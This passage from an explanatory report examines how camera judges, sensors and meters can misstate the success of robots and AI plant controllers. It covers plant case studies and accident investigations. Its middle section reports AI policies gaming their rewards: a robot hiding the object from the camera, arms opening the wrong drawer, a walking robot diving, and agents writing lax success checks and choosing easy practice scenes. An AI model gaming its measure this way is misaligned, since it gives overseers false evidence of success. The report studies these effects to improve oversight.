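Existing methods follow this pattern, but it may not always hold, and the second row shows a possible exception. A rule such as "the screw is out if the arm has risen by the screw's length" takes little computation, gives an immediate result and is hard to satisfy with words alone. But it covers only one job, and an engineer has to write it, choose the sensors and keep them calibrated, whereas a vision-language model can judge a new task from its instruction alone.

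Force and current readings are most promising for tasks where cameras are least reliable. In the assembly recordings where no judge scored above 0.60, success depended on contact, which a force sensor measures directly. Four of the collections in *FailBench* include force or sound recordings, but the tests used only pictures, so the results don't show how much the extra readings would have helped. The force measurements on assembly robots discussed earlier suggest that the benefit depends on the type of failure, since they revealed a misaligned plug almost every time but not a missing screw.

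The choice of sensor also depends on whether the robot is still holding the object. During a grasp, finger position and joint torque show whether something is in the hand and roughly what it weighs. Once the gripper opens, those readings no longer provide information about the object, which may be why the automatic checks in *RUIBench* did better on grasps than on placements. Confirming a placement takes a sensor at the destination, such as a scale under a closed bin. If the controller reports putting a half-kilogram part in the bin but the scale shows no change, the part is somewhere else. The scale can't show whether it was the right part, so a camera would still have to identify it before the robot let go.

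## Training experiments in which an AI optimises the measured result

Most of the judges in the previous section scored robots that did not learn from the scores. If a score is used as the reward in training, or to choose which version of a program to keep, the robot's behaviour shifts towards whatever raises the score. A measure that worked well on earlier behaviour can then fail, even though the measure itself is the same.

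In an early example, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a person repeatedly watched two short clips of a simulated robot and picked the better one. Software fitted a reward function to these choices, and reinforcement learning trained the robot to maximise it. One robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

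The general worry has three premises:

1. The measure tracks the outcome on past behaviour.
2. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common.
3. Some behaviour scores well without achieving the outcome.

If all three are true, training can produce more failures that look like successes, and people can't predict this from the measure's good record. It happens only if the robot can produce such behaviour and the behaviour scores better than whatever it replaces.

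### Opening the wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a neural network that estimates the probability of success from eight camera frames and the instruction. The researchers used the simulator's internal data, which Robometer could not access, to check which drawers had moved. They counted a "wrong-object failure" if the robot didn't open the middle drawer but pulled the upper one out by more than 20 millimetres. As a control, they trained other copies of the robot on the simulator's record of task completion.

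| Reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Simulator's record | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The increase of 1.6 points is within the margin of error. The success rate rose with both rewards, so someone who watched only that rate would have been satisfied with Robometer.

Robometer had also passed the usual accuracy test. Given a random success and a random failure from the robot before training, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure was a wrong drawer, however, it did so only 54% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The overall figure hides this weakness because wrong drawers made up only 17% of the failures. In the other 83%, the robot mostly made little progress, and Robometer recognised those failures about 91% of the time:

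0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85.

The measure did track the outcome on past behaviour, but only on average.

Why did training increase both kinds of result? Many training methods reward high scores while penalising the policy for moving too far from its original behaviour. The best policy under this rule changes how often each kind of run occurs:

new share ∝ old share × e^(score / β),

where a larger β holds the policy closer to its starting point. Before training, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong drawers, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. The table applies the rule with β = 0.5, treating every run as if it earned the average for its kind.

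| Kind of run | Share before | Multiplied by | Share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 17% | 3.60 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 3.39 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 1.43 | 47% |

After training, about 27% of runs were successes and about 25% were wrong-drawer runs. Wrong-drawer runs can become more common if they score higher than the runs they replace, even if they don't score higher than successes. Here, the replaced runs were mostly failures with little progress.

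The same reasoning predicts when a flawed measure will do no harm. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a decoy cube. It chose a cube by its position, so a wrong stack replaced a correct one, and the effect of training depended on which of the two scored higher. Luo and colleagues predicted before training that wrong stacks would increase in one of three layouts. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that layout and disappeared in the other two.

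The researchers did all the training in simulation, then tested the drawer policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each. The robot opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the simulator's record. The difference of 14.2 percentage points between the results for the two rewards has a margin of error of about 10 points, so its size is uncertain.

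Even a simulator measures success using checks that somebody designed. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) describes simulator checks that record a success when a robot has done only part of a task or has only briefly passed through the right position.

### The failures that remain

A judge can also become less reliable when it plays no part in training. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the ManiSkill simulator to study a robot arm that had to put a 4-centimetre cube in a tray and let go. They called an attempt a "hover" if it ended with the gripper still holding the cube above the tray's floor. After every 100 attempts, software kept the ones the simulator confirmed as successes and adjusted the robot's movements to resemble them. A vision-language model judged an image of each attempt, but its verdicts didn't affect the robot.

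| | Without learning | With learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successes, as a share of attempts | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Hovers, as a share of attempts | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Share of hovers that the judge accepted | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Accepted hovers, as a share of attempts | 5.0% | 0.9% |

The robot improved greatly with learning, and undetected hovers became rarer. But the judge missed half of the hovers that remained, up from just under a third. The likely reason is the tray's 2-centimetre rim. When a cube is held just below the top of the rim, the rim can hide the gap beneath it from a low camera in front. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the top of the rim and none of 160 above it. Hovers below the rim made up 31% of all hovers without learning and 53% with it.

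The adjustment procedure itself caused part of this shift. Even when the software kept every attempt, including failures, the share of hovers that the judge accepted rose to 41%. The result also comes from only one combination of task, judge and camera.

*ReSkill* (2026) found a similar pattern in robot programs that software revises after failures. In the later attempts at storing tools, 176 of 202 succeeded, and 24 of the 26 failures passed the program's own checks on each step. One would expect this if revision mainly removes the failures that the checks can detect.

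Guan and colleagues also let judges choose the training data. One judge tended to accept attempts that left the cube on the table behind the tray, and after training on its choices, 15.4% of attempts ended that way. The researchers then repeated the training with the judge's verdicts shuffled, separately among successful attempts and among failed ones. Each batch still contained the same number of mistakes, but the mistakes no longer favoured any particular behaviour. The random errors largely cancelled out, and only 1.2% of attempts ended with the cube behind the tray. The effect was clear in only four of eight combinations of judge, task and camera.

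### A check the agent wrote itself

Selection can do damage even without training a neural network. In *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents improved robot programs through practice in simulation. One agent wrote the success check described earlier, which was wrong on 91% of the 699 attempts it passed. Only three of the 16 attempts used to calibrate it were failures, and in all three the object had not moved at all, so the check couldn't be calibrated to detect an object that had moved to the wrong place. A pass made the robot stop without trying another grasp 637 times.

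This was one run, and bad luck may explain some of it. But *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) reports that agents' own checks missed about half the failures in two video games and 89% in a software benchmark. In a third game, they missed few or none.

On real robots, Wang and colleagues used an outside evaluator, but the agent still arranged the scene for each practice attempt. Practice ended early if the robot succeeded ten times in a row, which happened with six programs. Only one of them then succeeded in all ten scenes that a person had set up, and two succeeded in just four. When the task was to push a T-shaped block into place, only 10 of Claude Opus 5's 64 practice attempts required turning the block by more than 90°, compared with six of the ten test scenes. Even if every practice verdict was correct, the results could have overstated the robot's ability. An AI controller in a plant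 could similarly get misleadingly good readings by avoiding difficult operating conditions.

### Imperfect rewards that worked

Training on an imperfect measure can still help a lot. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained a vision-language model to rate videos of robots from 1 to 5. To give the model enough examples of failure, the researchers paired videos of successful attempts with different instructions and cut other videos short. They then trained a real robot arm with the model's ratings as its only reward, and compared the results with training on ratings from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and on a person's verdicts. The table gives the success rates over 20 trials.

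| Reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person's verdicts | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward's gains are far too large to be chance. The person's verdicts produced better results still, but on the drawer task the difference was only two trials out of 20. In simulation, Lee and colleagues also found that more accurate reward models produced more successful robots, with a correlation of 0.83. So a model's accuracy on past attempts helps predict whether it will be useful in training.

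However, when Luo and colleagues used RoboReward in their own drawer experiment, wrong-object failures rose by 11.6 points, while success rose by only 5.9. The two results are compatible, because a success rate doesn't show how the remaining failures have changed. The amount of training also differed. The real arm trained for 6,000 steps, with at most 70 per attempt, so it made at least 86 attempts, whereas each main run in *CriticHack* made 5,040. More attempts give a policy more chances to find a measure's errors. In another of Luo and colleagues' setups, where training concentrated on the highest-scoring movements, the policy came to choose mostly wrong drawers and its success rate fell.

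General-purpose models seem especially easy to exploit when they are used to reward robots. According to *SOLE-R1* (2026), models such as GPT-5 failed in this role mainly because robots learned behaviour that only looked like progress. A model trained specifically to reward robots more often failed because its signal was too weak. A weak signal wastes training time, but it is easier to notice because the score stays low.

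### Rewards from motion sensors

The same problem occurs with sensors other than cameras. Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, trained a four-legged robot to walk in the real world, with a reward based on its forward speed. At first they measured speed along the robot's own body, and the robot dived onto its head. If a robot tips 60° nose-down and falls at 1 metre per second, its speed along its body is

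1 × sin 60° ≈ 0.87 m/s,

although it isn't moving across the ground at all. The researchers solved this by counting only the part of the speed parallel to the ground.

The robot's speed estimate was also consistently too low compared with an external tracking system. The robot still learned to walk in about 20 minutes, presumably because walking faster raised the estimate anyway. A large error that affects all behaviour alike may harm training less than a small one that favours the wrong behaviour.

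In *Gait in Eight* (2025), a walking robot's main reward was its estimated speed, which was also the hardest quantity to estimate accurately. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) builds a motion-sensor fault into a simulated robot, so that moving fast with hard contact inflates the reward. The researchers judge the robot by its reward without this bonus.

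### Evidence kept out of training

One remedy is to reserve some evidence for checking the result. Gao, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates*, in which a small humanoid robot learned to dribble a football into a goal. The robot earned a bonus whenever it estimated that the ball had crossed the goal line. Because it could earn this bonus without scoring, the researchers counted the real goals separately. With their best method, the robot scored nine real goals in about an hour of training.

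Wan and colleagues propose a ratio for this comparison:

share of the gain confirmed = gain on the held-out measure / gain on the training measure.

Suppose the success rate rises from 40% to 90% according to the training judge, but only from 40% to 60% according to a held-out sensor. The ratio of the sensor's gain to the judge's gain is 20/50 = 0.4, so less than half of the improvement appears in the sensor readings.

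A ratio near one is reassuring only if the two measures have different weaknesses. RoboReward would have been a poor held-out check on Robometer, because it gave successes and attempts on the wrong drawer the same average score, 0.95. A position sensor on each drawer would have distinguished them. The distance between the gripper's fingers can show that it is still holding a cube, even if the tray's rim hides the gap from the camera.

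Such readings have limits too. In some of *SEAR*'s simulated attempts, the program recorded how wide the gripper was when it closed. It had closed on nothing in 78% of the failed attempts but also in 18% of the successful ones, perhaps because the robot tried again. If half of all attempts fail, an empty grip raises the probability of failure to

0.78 / (0.78 + 0.18) ≈ 81%.

The held-out measure also loses its independence if people use it to choose between trained policies. Suppose 20 policies are equally good and the held-out success rate has a random error of 5 points. The policy with the highest measured rate will appear about 9 points better than it is, so its final test needs new data.

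The training measure can also include better evidence. For one judge in the tray experiments, requiring approval from a second camera angle raised the robot's final success rate from 75.6% to 94.0%. Raising the approval threshold alone can lower the success rate. In a cube-stacking task, a very strict threshold rejected about two thirds of genuine successes, and the robot's final success rate fell from 91.4% to 72.8%.

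Luo and colleagues fixed their drawer reward by changing the images that Robometer scored. Before each attempt was scored, software copied the simulated scene and put every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, so opening the wrong drawer earned no extra reward. Success rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-object failures rose by only 1.9. This fix needs a simulator, because software can't reset the objects in a real room.

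Human checks may be most useful before training starts. Luo and colleagues had the untrained robot make between 120 and 512 attempts, labelled each one, and compared the average score of wrong-object failures with that of the attempts those failures would replace. The comparison correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase in all nine main experiments, although two of the predictions were made after training. The simulator supplied the labels, but a person could provide them by watching videos. Labelling every attempt in a training run would take at least ten times as much work.

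Spot checks after training have to be large enough to find rare failures. If 5% of attempts are false successes, inspecting 60 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. For the trained tray robot, whose accepted hovers made up 0.9% of attempts, a 95% chance requires about 330 inspections. The inspector also needs better evidence than the judge had, because a camera image misled the people in the 2017 experiment.

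These remedies apply when an AI exploits a poor measure. Preventing an AI from altering a sensor or its stored readings is a separate security problem, which requires keeping both out of the AI's reach.

### Temperature, vibration and energy

None of these experiments used temperature, vibration or energy readings as the reward. *RoboReward* and the experiments with the walking robots and the football robot included training on real machines, but the clearest comparisons between a flawed reward and an accurate one come from simulation. The experiments show how the problem arises, but their percentages can't be used to estimate how often it occurs in a plant.

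Plant controllers can learn from rewards based on sensor readings. A controller rewarded for low vibration could run a machine with an unbalanced shaft 10% slower. The shaking force is proportional to the square of the speed, so it would fall by 19% even though the shaft was still unbalanced. A separate record of shaft speed would reveal the slowdown.

The hot-water tank's reward has a similar weakness. It is higher when the thermometer reads close to 60 °C and when the tank uses less electricity. Suppose the tank also has a small heater right beside the thermometer. Heating all 200 litres from 15 °C to 60 °C takes about 10.5 kilowatt-hours, while heating only the 20 litres around the thermometer takes about 1. Both bring the reading to 60 °C, so heating only the 20 litres earns the higher reward.

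A thermometer near the tap would show that the water there is cold. The electricity meter would too, because one kilowatt-hour can warm the whole tank by only about 4 °C, but somebody would have to compare its reading with the energy the job should have taken. The reward function instead gives the policy a higher score for the suspiciously low reading.

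## Records from working plants run by AI

Companies have used reinforcement-learning policies to set valves in working chemical plants since at least 2022. Most of the published evidence that these controllers work comes from level, steam and power meters. Unlike the experiments described so far, the longest of these records cover years of real weather, maintenance and changing raw materials. But nearly all the records come from the companies that sold or bought the controllers.

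### Two valves in Yokkaichi

The fullest record is from Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials makes butadiene for synthetic rubber at a plant that belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022. A distillation column separates the butadiene from other hydrocarbons that boil at nearly the same temperature. According to Yokogawa, the automation company that supplied the AI controller, the column runs on waste heat and steam, and two valves in the heating system have to keep the column's liquid level steady. Swings in the level can make the product less pure, and it wastes money to use steam when waste heat would be enough.

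Operators set both valves by hand because neither ordinary feedback control nor model-based "advanced process control" had coped with disturbances such as changes in the weather. They did this about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 article that Yokogawa sponsored. ENEOS Materials picked the column because the company didn't want to replace automatic control that already worked.

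Trial and error on a real column would be risky, so the engineers trained the policy in a simulator. They built the simulator from the plant's design information and operating data. After training, they gave the policy more control in stages.

| Stage | Who set the valves | What the stage could show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on the simulator | The AI, in simulation | Whether the policy works on a plant that behaves like the model |
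| Replay of past plant data | Operators, at the time | How the AI's settings would have differed from theirs |
| Six months of advice | Operators, who entered the AI's settings if they accepted them | What the accepted settings did to the real column |
| Direct control | The AI | What all of its settings do |

Yokogawa (2022) reports that the engineers used past data to check whether the policy was stable and what it did when problems occurred. With live data, they also checked whether the product met its specification and whether experienced operators were satisfied with the advice. They went back to training if they couldn't explain the policy's behaviour or if its energy benefit was unclear.

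A replay can't show the result of a different setting. If an operator opened a valve to 40% and the AI would have chosen 55%, the recorded level still reflects 40%. The advice stage tests the AI's choices on the real column, but only those the operators accepted. Suppose the AI makes one decision every 15 minutes and operators rejected 2% of them. Once it had direct control, it would make similar moves about twice a day, and no reading from the advice stage would show their effect. Engineers could use a log of rejected settings to decide what to watch for when direct control begins.

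From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the policy set the valves itself for 840 consecutive hours. No operator took over, and all the product met its specification. The lack of takeovers is weaker evidence than it seems, because the number of takeovers in a test depends partly on how much unfamiliar behaviour people will tolerate. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators during the run, asking whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of.

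By 2026, AI had controlled the column for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and seasonal temperature changes of about 40 °C. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told Yokogawa's user conference that the model had caused no problems in that time. The four years probably include more than one version of the policy, so it is less clear how long any one version has run. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the same model stayed in use after a maintenance shutdown, but the company's case study describes a new, more stable version that started after a shutdown in April 2022. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns.

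### Level, purity and steam as evidence

The policy keeps the column's measured level within 5% of its target. As with the hot-water tank's thermometer, this shows that the loop is stable but is poor evidence of the true level.

Product purity is better evidence, provided the policy doesn't use the analyser that measures it. Impure butadiene would probably also cause trouble in the ENEOS Materials polymerisation plant downstream of the column.

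The companies report a 40% cut in steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions compared with manual control. According to a footnote in Yokogawa's 2023 announcement, the comparison is with the steam "previously used to maintain the liquid level", which may be much less than all the steam the column uses. Suppose a column uses 10 tonnes of steam an hour, 3 of them to hold the level. A 40% cut in those 3 tonnes saves 1.2 tonnes, or 12% of the total.

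An energy balance could test such a saving. The policy is supposed to replace steam with waste heat, so if the column needs as much heat as before, the waste-heat stream has to supply the difference. A kilogram of steam gives up about 2,100 kilojoules when it condenses. For 1.2 tonnes an hour, this is

1,200 × 2,100 / 3,600 = 700 kW.

If the temperature and flow readings for the waste-heat stream show an extra 700 kW going into the column, the steam meter agrees with the heat balance. If the readings don't show this, the steam meter may be wrong, or the column may be getting less heat and separating the product less thoroughly.

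*スマート保安事例集*, a casebook of subsidised safety projects from Japan's economy ministry (METI), describes two more systems from the Yokkaichi project. One uses AI to monitor the state of the process, and the other measures the effect of the AI controller. Separate software like this can catch a policy that behaves oddly, but it would have the same blind spot as the controller if it relied on the same level sensor.

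The casebook also predicts that AI control will save about 70 person-days of work a year. This is plausible because adjusting a valve every 15 minutes means about 35,000 adjustments a year, which would take 73 eight-hour days at one minute each.

### A gas plant, a refinery and a system that only advises

Yokogawa (2025) reported that several AI agents based on the same algorithm were controlling a unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The unit uses an amine solution to remove acid gases such as hydrogen sulphide from natural gas, then uses steam to drive those gases out so that the solution can be reused. Yokogawa again trained the agents on a simulator and introduced them in three phases. It reported that amine and steam use fell by 10% to 15%, power use fell by about 5%, and manual interventions became far less frequent.

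Yokogawa described these as initial results, with a detailed evaluation still under way. The announcement doesn't include figures for how much acid gas was left in the product, which matters because a plant can save both amine and steam by cleaning the gas less thoroughly. A 10% drop in incoming acid gas would also reduce the amount of amine the plant needs under any competent controller.

Another Japanese company in the same group, ENEOS Corporation, developed its own controller with the AI company Preferred Networks. The controller has run a butadiene unit at the Kawasaki refinery continuously since January 2023, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023). ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* says the system also runs a crude-oil distillation unit, where it controls 24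 key quantities and monitors 930 sensors. The companies report better economy and efficiency than under manual operation.

At Evonik Oxeno, a German chemical business, engineers simulated more than a million operating conditions and trained AI models on the results. At plants in Marl and Antwerp, these models now recommend operating conditions within seconds. The best-documented use is the distillation of 1-butene, a chemical raw material. Evonik reported in November 2026 that steam use in this distillation had fallen by around 6% and that operators still make the final decision.

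When a model recommends settings and operators decide whether to use them, the saving depends on both the model and the operators. If operators follow only half the recommendations, the metered saving reflects that half, plus whatever they learned from the rest. Comparing days when they followed the advice with days when they didn't doesn't reliably isolate the effect of the advice, because operators are more likely to ignore it when the plant is behaving unusually. Any such analysis requires the recommended and actual settings to be recorded together.

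Much of Evonik's saving comes from thinner safety margins. Operators often make a product purer than necessary so that it never falls below specification, which takes extra energy. Running closer to the limit saves steam, but the analyser then has to be more accurate to show that the product is within specification. Suppose the limit is 99.0% and the analyser has a standard uncertainty of 0.2 points. If it reads 99.5%, the chance that the product is below the limit is about 0.6%. If it reads 99.2%, the chance is 16%.

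The best-known figures for this kind of AI control are older and come from Google's data centres. Google announced in 2016 that software from its subsidiary DeepMind had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. In 2018 it described a version that controlled the cooling directly and saved about 30% on average. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a paper from Google and DeepMind, reports smaller savings of about 9% and 13% at two other facilities. These results don't contradict the earlier ones, because the sites and their previous controllers differed, but they suggest that 40% is a poor guide to savings elsewhere.

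### From a meter reading to a saving

No meter measures a saving. An analyst has to estimate how much the plant would have used without the AI and subtract what it did use:

saving = predicted use without the AI − measured use.

Suppose a plant's steam use falls from 10 to 8 tonnes an hour after it switches to an AI controller, while its throughput falls by 10%. If steam use is proportional to throughput, the plant would have needed only 9 tonnes an hour without the controller, so the saving is 1 tonne out of 9, or 11%. Comparing steam use before and after without adjusting for throughput gives a saving of 20%.

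Steam use is rarely exactly proportional to throughput, because a column loses heat through its walls and needs some boiling even when little material passes through. The result depends on how much of the steam use is fixed.

| Fixed part of the original 10 tonnes | Predicted use at 90% throughput | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.0 tonnes | 11% |
| 4 tonnes | 9.4 tonnes | 15% |
| All of it | 10.0 tonnes | 20% |

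Analysts estimate the fixed part from records made before the AI took over, usually by fitting an equation that relates steam use to throughput, outdoor temperature and feed composition. The fit is reliable only for conditions those records cover. If the plant never ran below 95% throughput under manual control, the prediction at 90% is an extrapolation.

The meaning of Evonik's 6% steam reduction depends on the baseline. Evonik reports it as a fall in "specific" steam consumption, which normally means steam per tonne of product. Chemical Processing, a trade magazine describing a paper by Evonik's researchers, reports a 6% fall in daily steam consumption since late 2024. The two figures are equivalent only if average production stayed the same. If production also fell by 6%, daily steam consumption could have fallen that much with no improvement in efficiency. Evonik also reports that carbon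 dioxide emissions fell by more than 8.8%. A 6% cut in steam wouldn't normally reduce emissions by that much, so the emissions figure probably includes another saving or uses a different baseline.

The meter itself can also create an apparent saving. Many steam meters measure the pressure drop across a narrow opening in the pipe and calculate the flow as

flow = constant × √(density × pressure drop).

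If the steam pressure rises by 10%, the density rises by about the same amount. If the software still uses the old density, the reading is too low by a factor of √1.1, or nearly 5%. That error would account for most of a 6% saving, and averaging over months wouldn't remove it. Measuring the water that condenses from the steam provides an independent check.

Even with perfect meters, other changes to a plant can coincide with the switch to AI control. The Yokkaichi plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. Technicians also usually clean heat exchangers during shutdowns, and clean exchangers transfer more waste heat regardless of whether a person or the AI sets the valves. Anyone comparing manual control before a shutdown with AI control after it would therefore attribute the effect of the cleaning to the AI.

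The best remedy is to switch between the AI and the previous method while everything else stays the same. The plant could run for one day under each, in random order, and leave out the first hours after every switch so that the column can settle. If the difference in steam use between paired days has a standard deviation of 8%, 20 pairs give the average a standard error of

8 / √20 ≈ 1.8%.

A 6% saving would then be more than three standard errors from zero. Operators at Yokkaichi can already switch from the AI to conventional operation, so the experiment should be technically possible. The manual days would use more steam and labour, though, and a company satisfied with its controller has little reason to pay for that.

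Such errors could more easily account for a 6% saving than a 40% saving. Four years of routine use is also evidence that the controller is worth having, since a plant would be unlikely to keep one that wasted steam or upset the column. It is weaker evidence for any particular percentage saving.

### What a clean record can miss

A short run without failures says little about rare ones. If failures occur at random at a constant rate, the highest rate compatible with none at all, at 95% confidence, is about three divided by the length of the record:

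- After 35 days without a failure, the true rate could still be one every 12 days.
- After four years, it could still be one every 16 months.
- Ruling out more than one failure in 100 years takes about 300 years of operation, for example ten years at 30 similar plants.

These figures assume that the policy and the conditions stay the same. If engineers install a new version, its record starts at zero, although experience with the old one is still useful. The 35-day run took place entirely in winter, so it was the following year of operation that showed how the policy behaved in summer.

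The calculation also assumes that somebody would notice each failure. Tests will usually catch off-specification product, but a column with a biased level sensor may look normal for months. A plant's record of "no problems" therefore means only that its readings and staff detected none.

Published records are also a selected sample. A company that tries an AI controller and switches it off after three weeks has little reason to announce this, and its supplier has even less. If ten plants try one and four give up, readers may see six reports of success and no failures. They can't work out the failure rate from those six reports, however careful the measurements were. Suppliers could help by publishing how many installations they started and how many are still running.

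More informative records would include how often operators took over, how often the policy reached one of its limits, and how often a protective system had to act. These events are more common than accidents, so they can show sooner that a controller is getting worse.

### Interlocks with their own sensors

At Yokkaichi, rule-based limits restrict what the AI can do, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks remain active. An interlock stops or blocks an action when a measured value crosses a limit. Sakura said the key principle was that the AI "was never the only safety barrier". Engineer Live's *AI agency* also reports that the Fadhili project left the plant's interlocks intact.

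An interlock adds little protection against a faulty sensor if it relies on that sensor. If the level sensor on a column sticks at a normal value while liquid is rising, neither the AI controller nor an interlock that uses the same reading will act. A second sensor, connected only to the interlock, would register the high level and trigger a shutdown.

The difference can be very large. In an invented example, the control sensor fails in this way once in 20 years on average. The interlock's own sensor fails unnoticed once in 50 years, and technicians test it every year. A failure begins, on average, halfway between two tests, so the sensor is out of action for about

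½ × 1 year / 50 years = 1% of the time.

| Arrangement | Average time between overfilled columns |
| --- | --- |
| Interlock uses the control sensor | 20 years |
| Interlock has its own sensor | 2,000 years |
| Interlock has its own sensor, but one control-sensor failure in ten affects both | About 180 years |

The last row shows the effect of common-cause failure, for instance when deposits block the connections of both sensors.

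IEC 61511, the main international standard for safety systems in the process industries, restricts the sharing of sensors between safety functions and ordinary control. Under its 2016 edition, a device that belongs to a safety function may not also serve ordinary control if its failure would create the danger the function is meant to prevent, unless an analysis has confirmed that the overall risk is acceptable. The level sensor in the example is such a device. The same reasoning applies to an AI policy, a conventional controller and a person reading the display, since a false reading would mislead all of them.

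Government guidance on AI is less specific about interlocks. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is voluntary guidance first published on 3 December 2025 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and partners in five other countries. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance recommends training staff to check an AI's output against other sensor readings, such as vibration, temperature or voltage, and against their own senses. Where an AI changes the control logic itself, the guidance suggests using safety limits or alternative sensors to decide when a person should step in. It doesn't require an interlock to have its own sensor.

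CISA and its partners also advise plants to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. The Yokkaichi column has run for years without anyone approving each valve setting, though it does follow the advice to keep a way back to conventional control and to test step by step before deployment. Requiring an operator to approve a setting every 15 minutes would remove much of the labour saving, and after thousands of good recommendations the operator might approve a bad one without looking closely. Occasional supervision may be enough for a slow column with well-tested interlocks. A reactor that can run away within minutes is different, because a person may not have time to help.

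The guidance is firmer for language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. An interlock can avoid the problem, because comparing a level with a fixed limit takes no AI. The limit also has to be out of the AI's reach, like the specification in the distillation tests.

The guidance favors designs that send data out of the plant's network without giving the AI system lasting access to that network. This suits an advisory system such as Evonik's, whose recommendations reach the plant through an operator. A policy that sets valves directly needs a connection into the network, which engineers have to restrict to the valves and ranges the policy needs.

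An interlock with its own sensor still protects only against exceeding the limit on what it measures. It won't detect impure product or wasted steam. If the AI saves energy by running the plant closer to its limits, the interlock can also have to act more often than its designers expected. In the example with separate sensors, ten times as many dangerous situations would shorten the average time between overfilled columns from 2,000 years to 200, even if the interlock stayed as reliable. Engineers who hand a column over to an AI should therefore check the interlock's design against the new way of running the plant, and then count how often it acts.

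## Investigations of accidents and errors in which readings misled

In 2005 a refinery in Texas and a fuel depot in England exploded after operators overfilled a vessel. Each vessel had a level sensor and a separate high-level switch, and both devices had failed. Official reports on accidents like these describe the readings people saw, the actual conditions and why they differed. Most of the systems had no AI, so the reports are evidence about sensors and the people who rely on them, but an AI controller in the same control room would have received the same readings.

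### A light that showed a command

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of feedwater. The pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose and a relief valve opened. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by John Kemeny, found that the valve opened as it should but failed to close when the pressure fell, so the reactor's cooling water kept escaping.

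A light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, but it suggested that the valve was shut. The plant had installed the light after an incident a year earlier in which the same valve stuck open, yet the light could not show whether the valve had responded to the signal.

BTW Media reports that operators stopped the leak about two hours and 22 minutes later by closing another valve in the same pipe. It lists several readings that contradicted the light: the drain pipe behind the valve was unusually hot, the sump in the reactor building was filling, radiation there was rising, and pressure in the cooling system was falling. Each could have had another cause (even a slightly leaky valve heats the pipe behind it, for example), but together they pointed to an open valve.

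The IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, counts the missing position indicator among the root causes and calls the command to close the valve "not an adequate proxy" for its position. A switch on the valve stem would have been better, though a valve can also leak when its stem is in the closed position. The operators needed to know whether water was getting out, and the pipe temperature was a more direct sign of that.

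### A level reading that fell as the tower filled

Unlike the light at Three Mile Island, which worked as designed, the level sensor at BP's refinery in Texas City gave a false but believable reading. On 23 March 2005, operators were restarting a 52-metre distillation tower. For more than three hours they pumped liquid in and let almost none out. The liquid overflowed into the relief system and escaped from a vent stack, and the vapour ignited, killing 15 people.

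The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) compares the level readings from a tower with the levels investigators calculated afterwards. The sensor covered only a 1.5-metre band near the bottom of the tower.

| Time | Reading | Level implied by the reading | Actual level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11:16 | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
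| 12:42 | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 13:04 | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The sensor worked by buoyancy. A solid body hung in the liquid, and the more of it the liquid covered, the less it appeared to weigh. Once the liquid covered it completely, adding more on top made no difference, and the reading depended only on the liquid's density. The CSB found that a submerged sensor would read 100% in a liquid of specific gravity 0.705, meaning 0.705 times as dense as water. In other liquids it would read approximately

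reading = specific gravity / 0.705.

The cold liquid had a specific gravity of about 0.67, which gives 95%. By the time the tower overflowed, the liquid at the bottom had reached about 149 °C and its specific gravity had dropped to 0.55:

0.55 / 0.705 = 78%.

This matches the display. The reading fell because the operators were heating the tower, so the level sensor was in effect measuring temperature.

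The data sheet for calibrating the sensor dated from 1975, when the tower held a different liquid. A sensor calibrated correctly for the hot liquid would have stayed at or above 100%, showing that the level was above the band but not whether it was one metre above or 40. Operators on this unit also often filled the tower above the band on purpose, because too low a level could damage the furnace.

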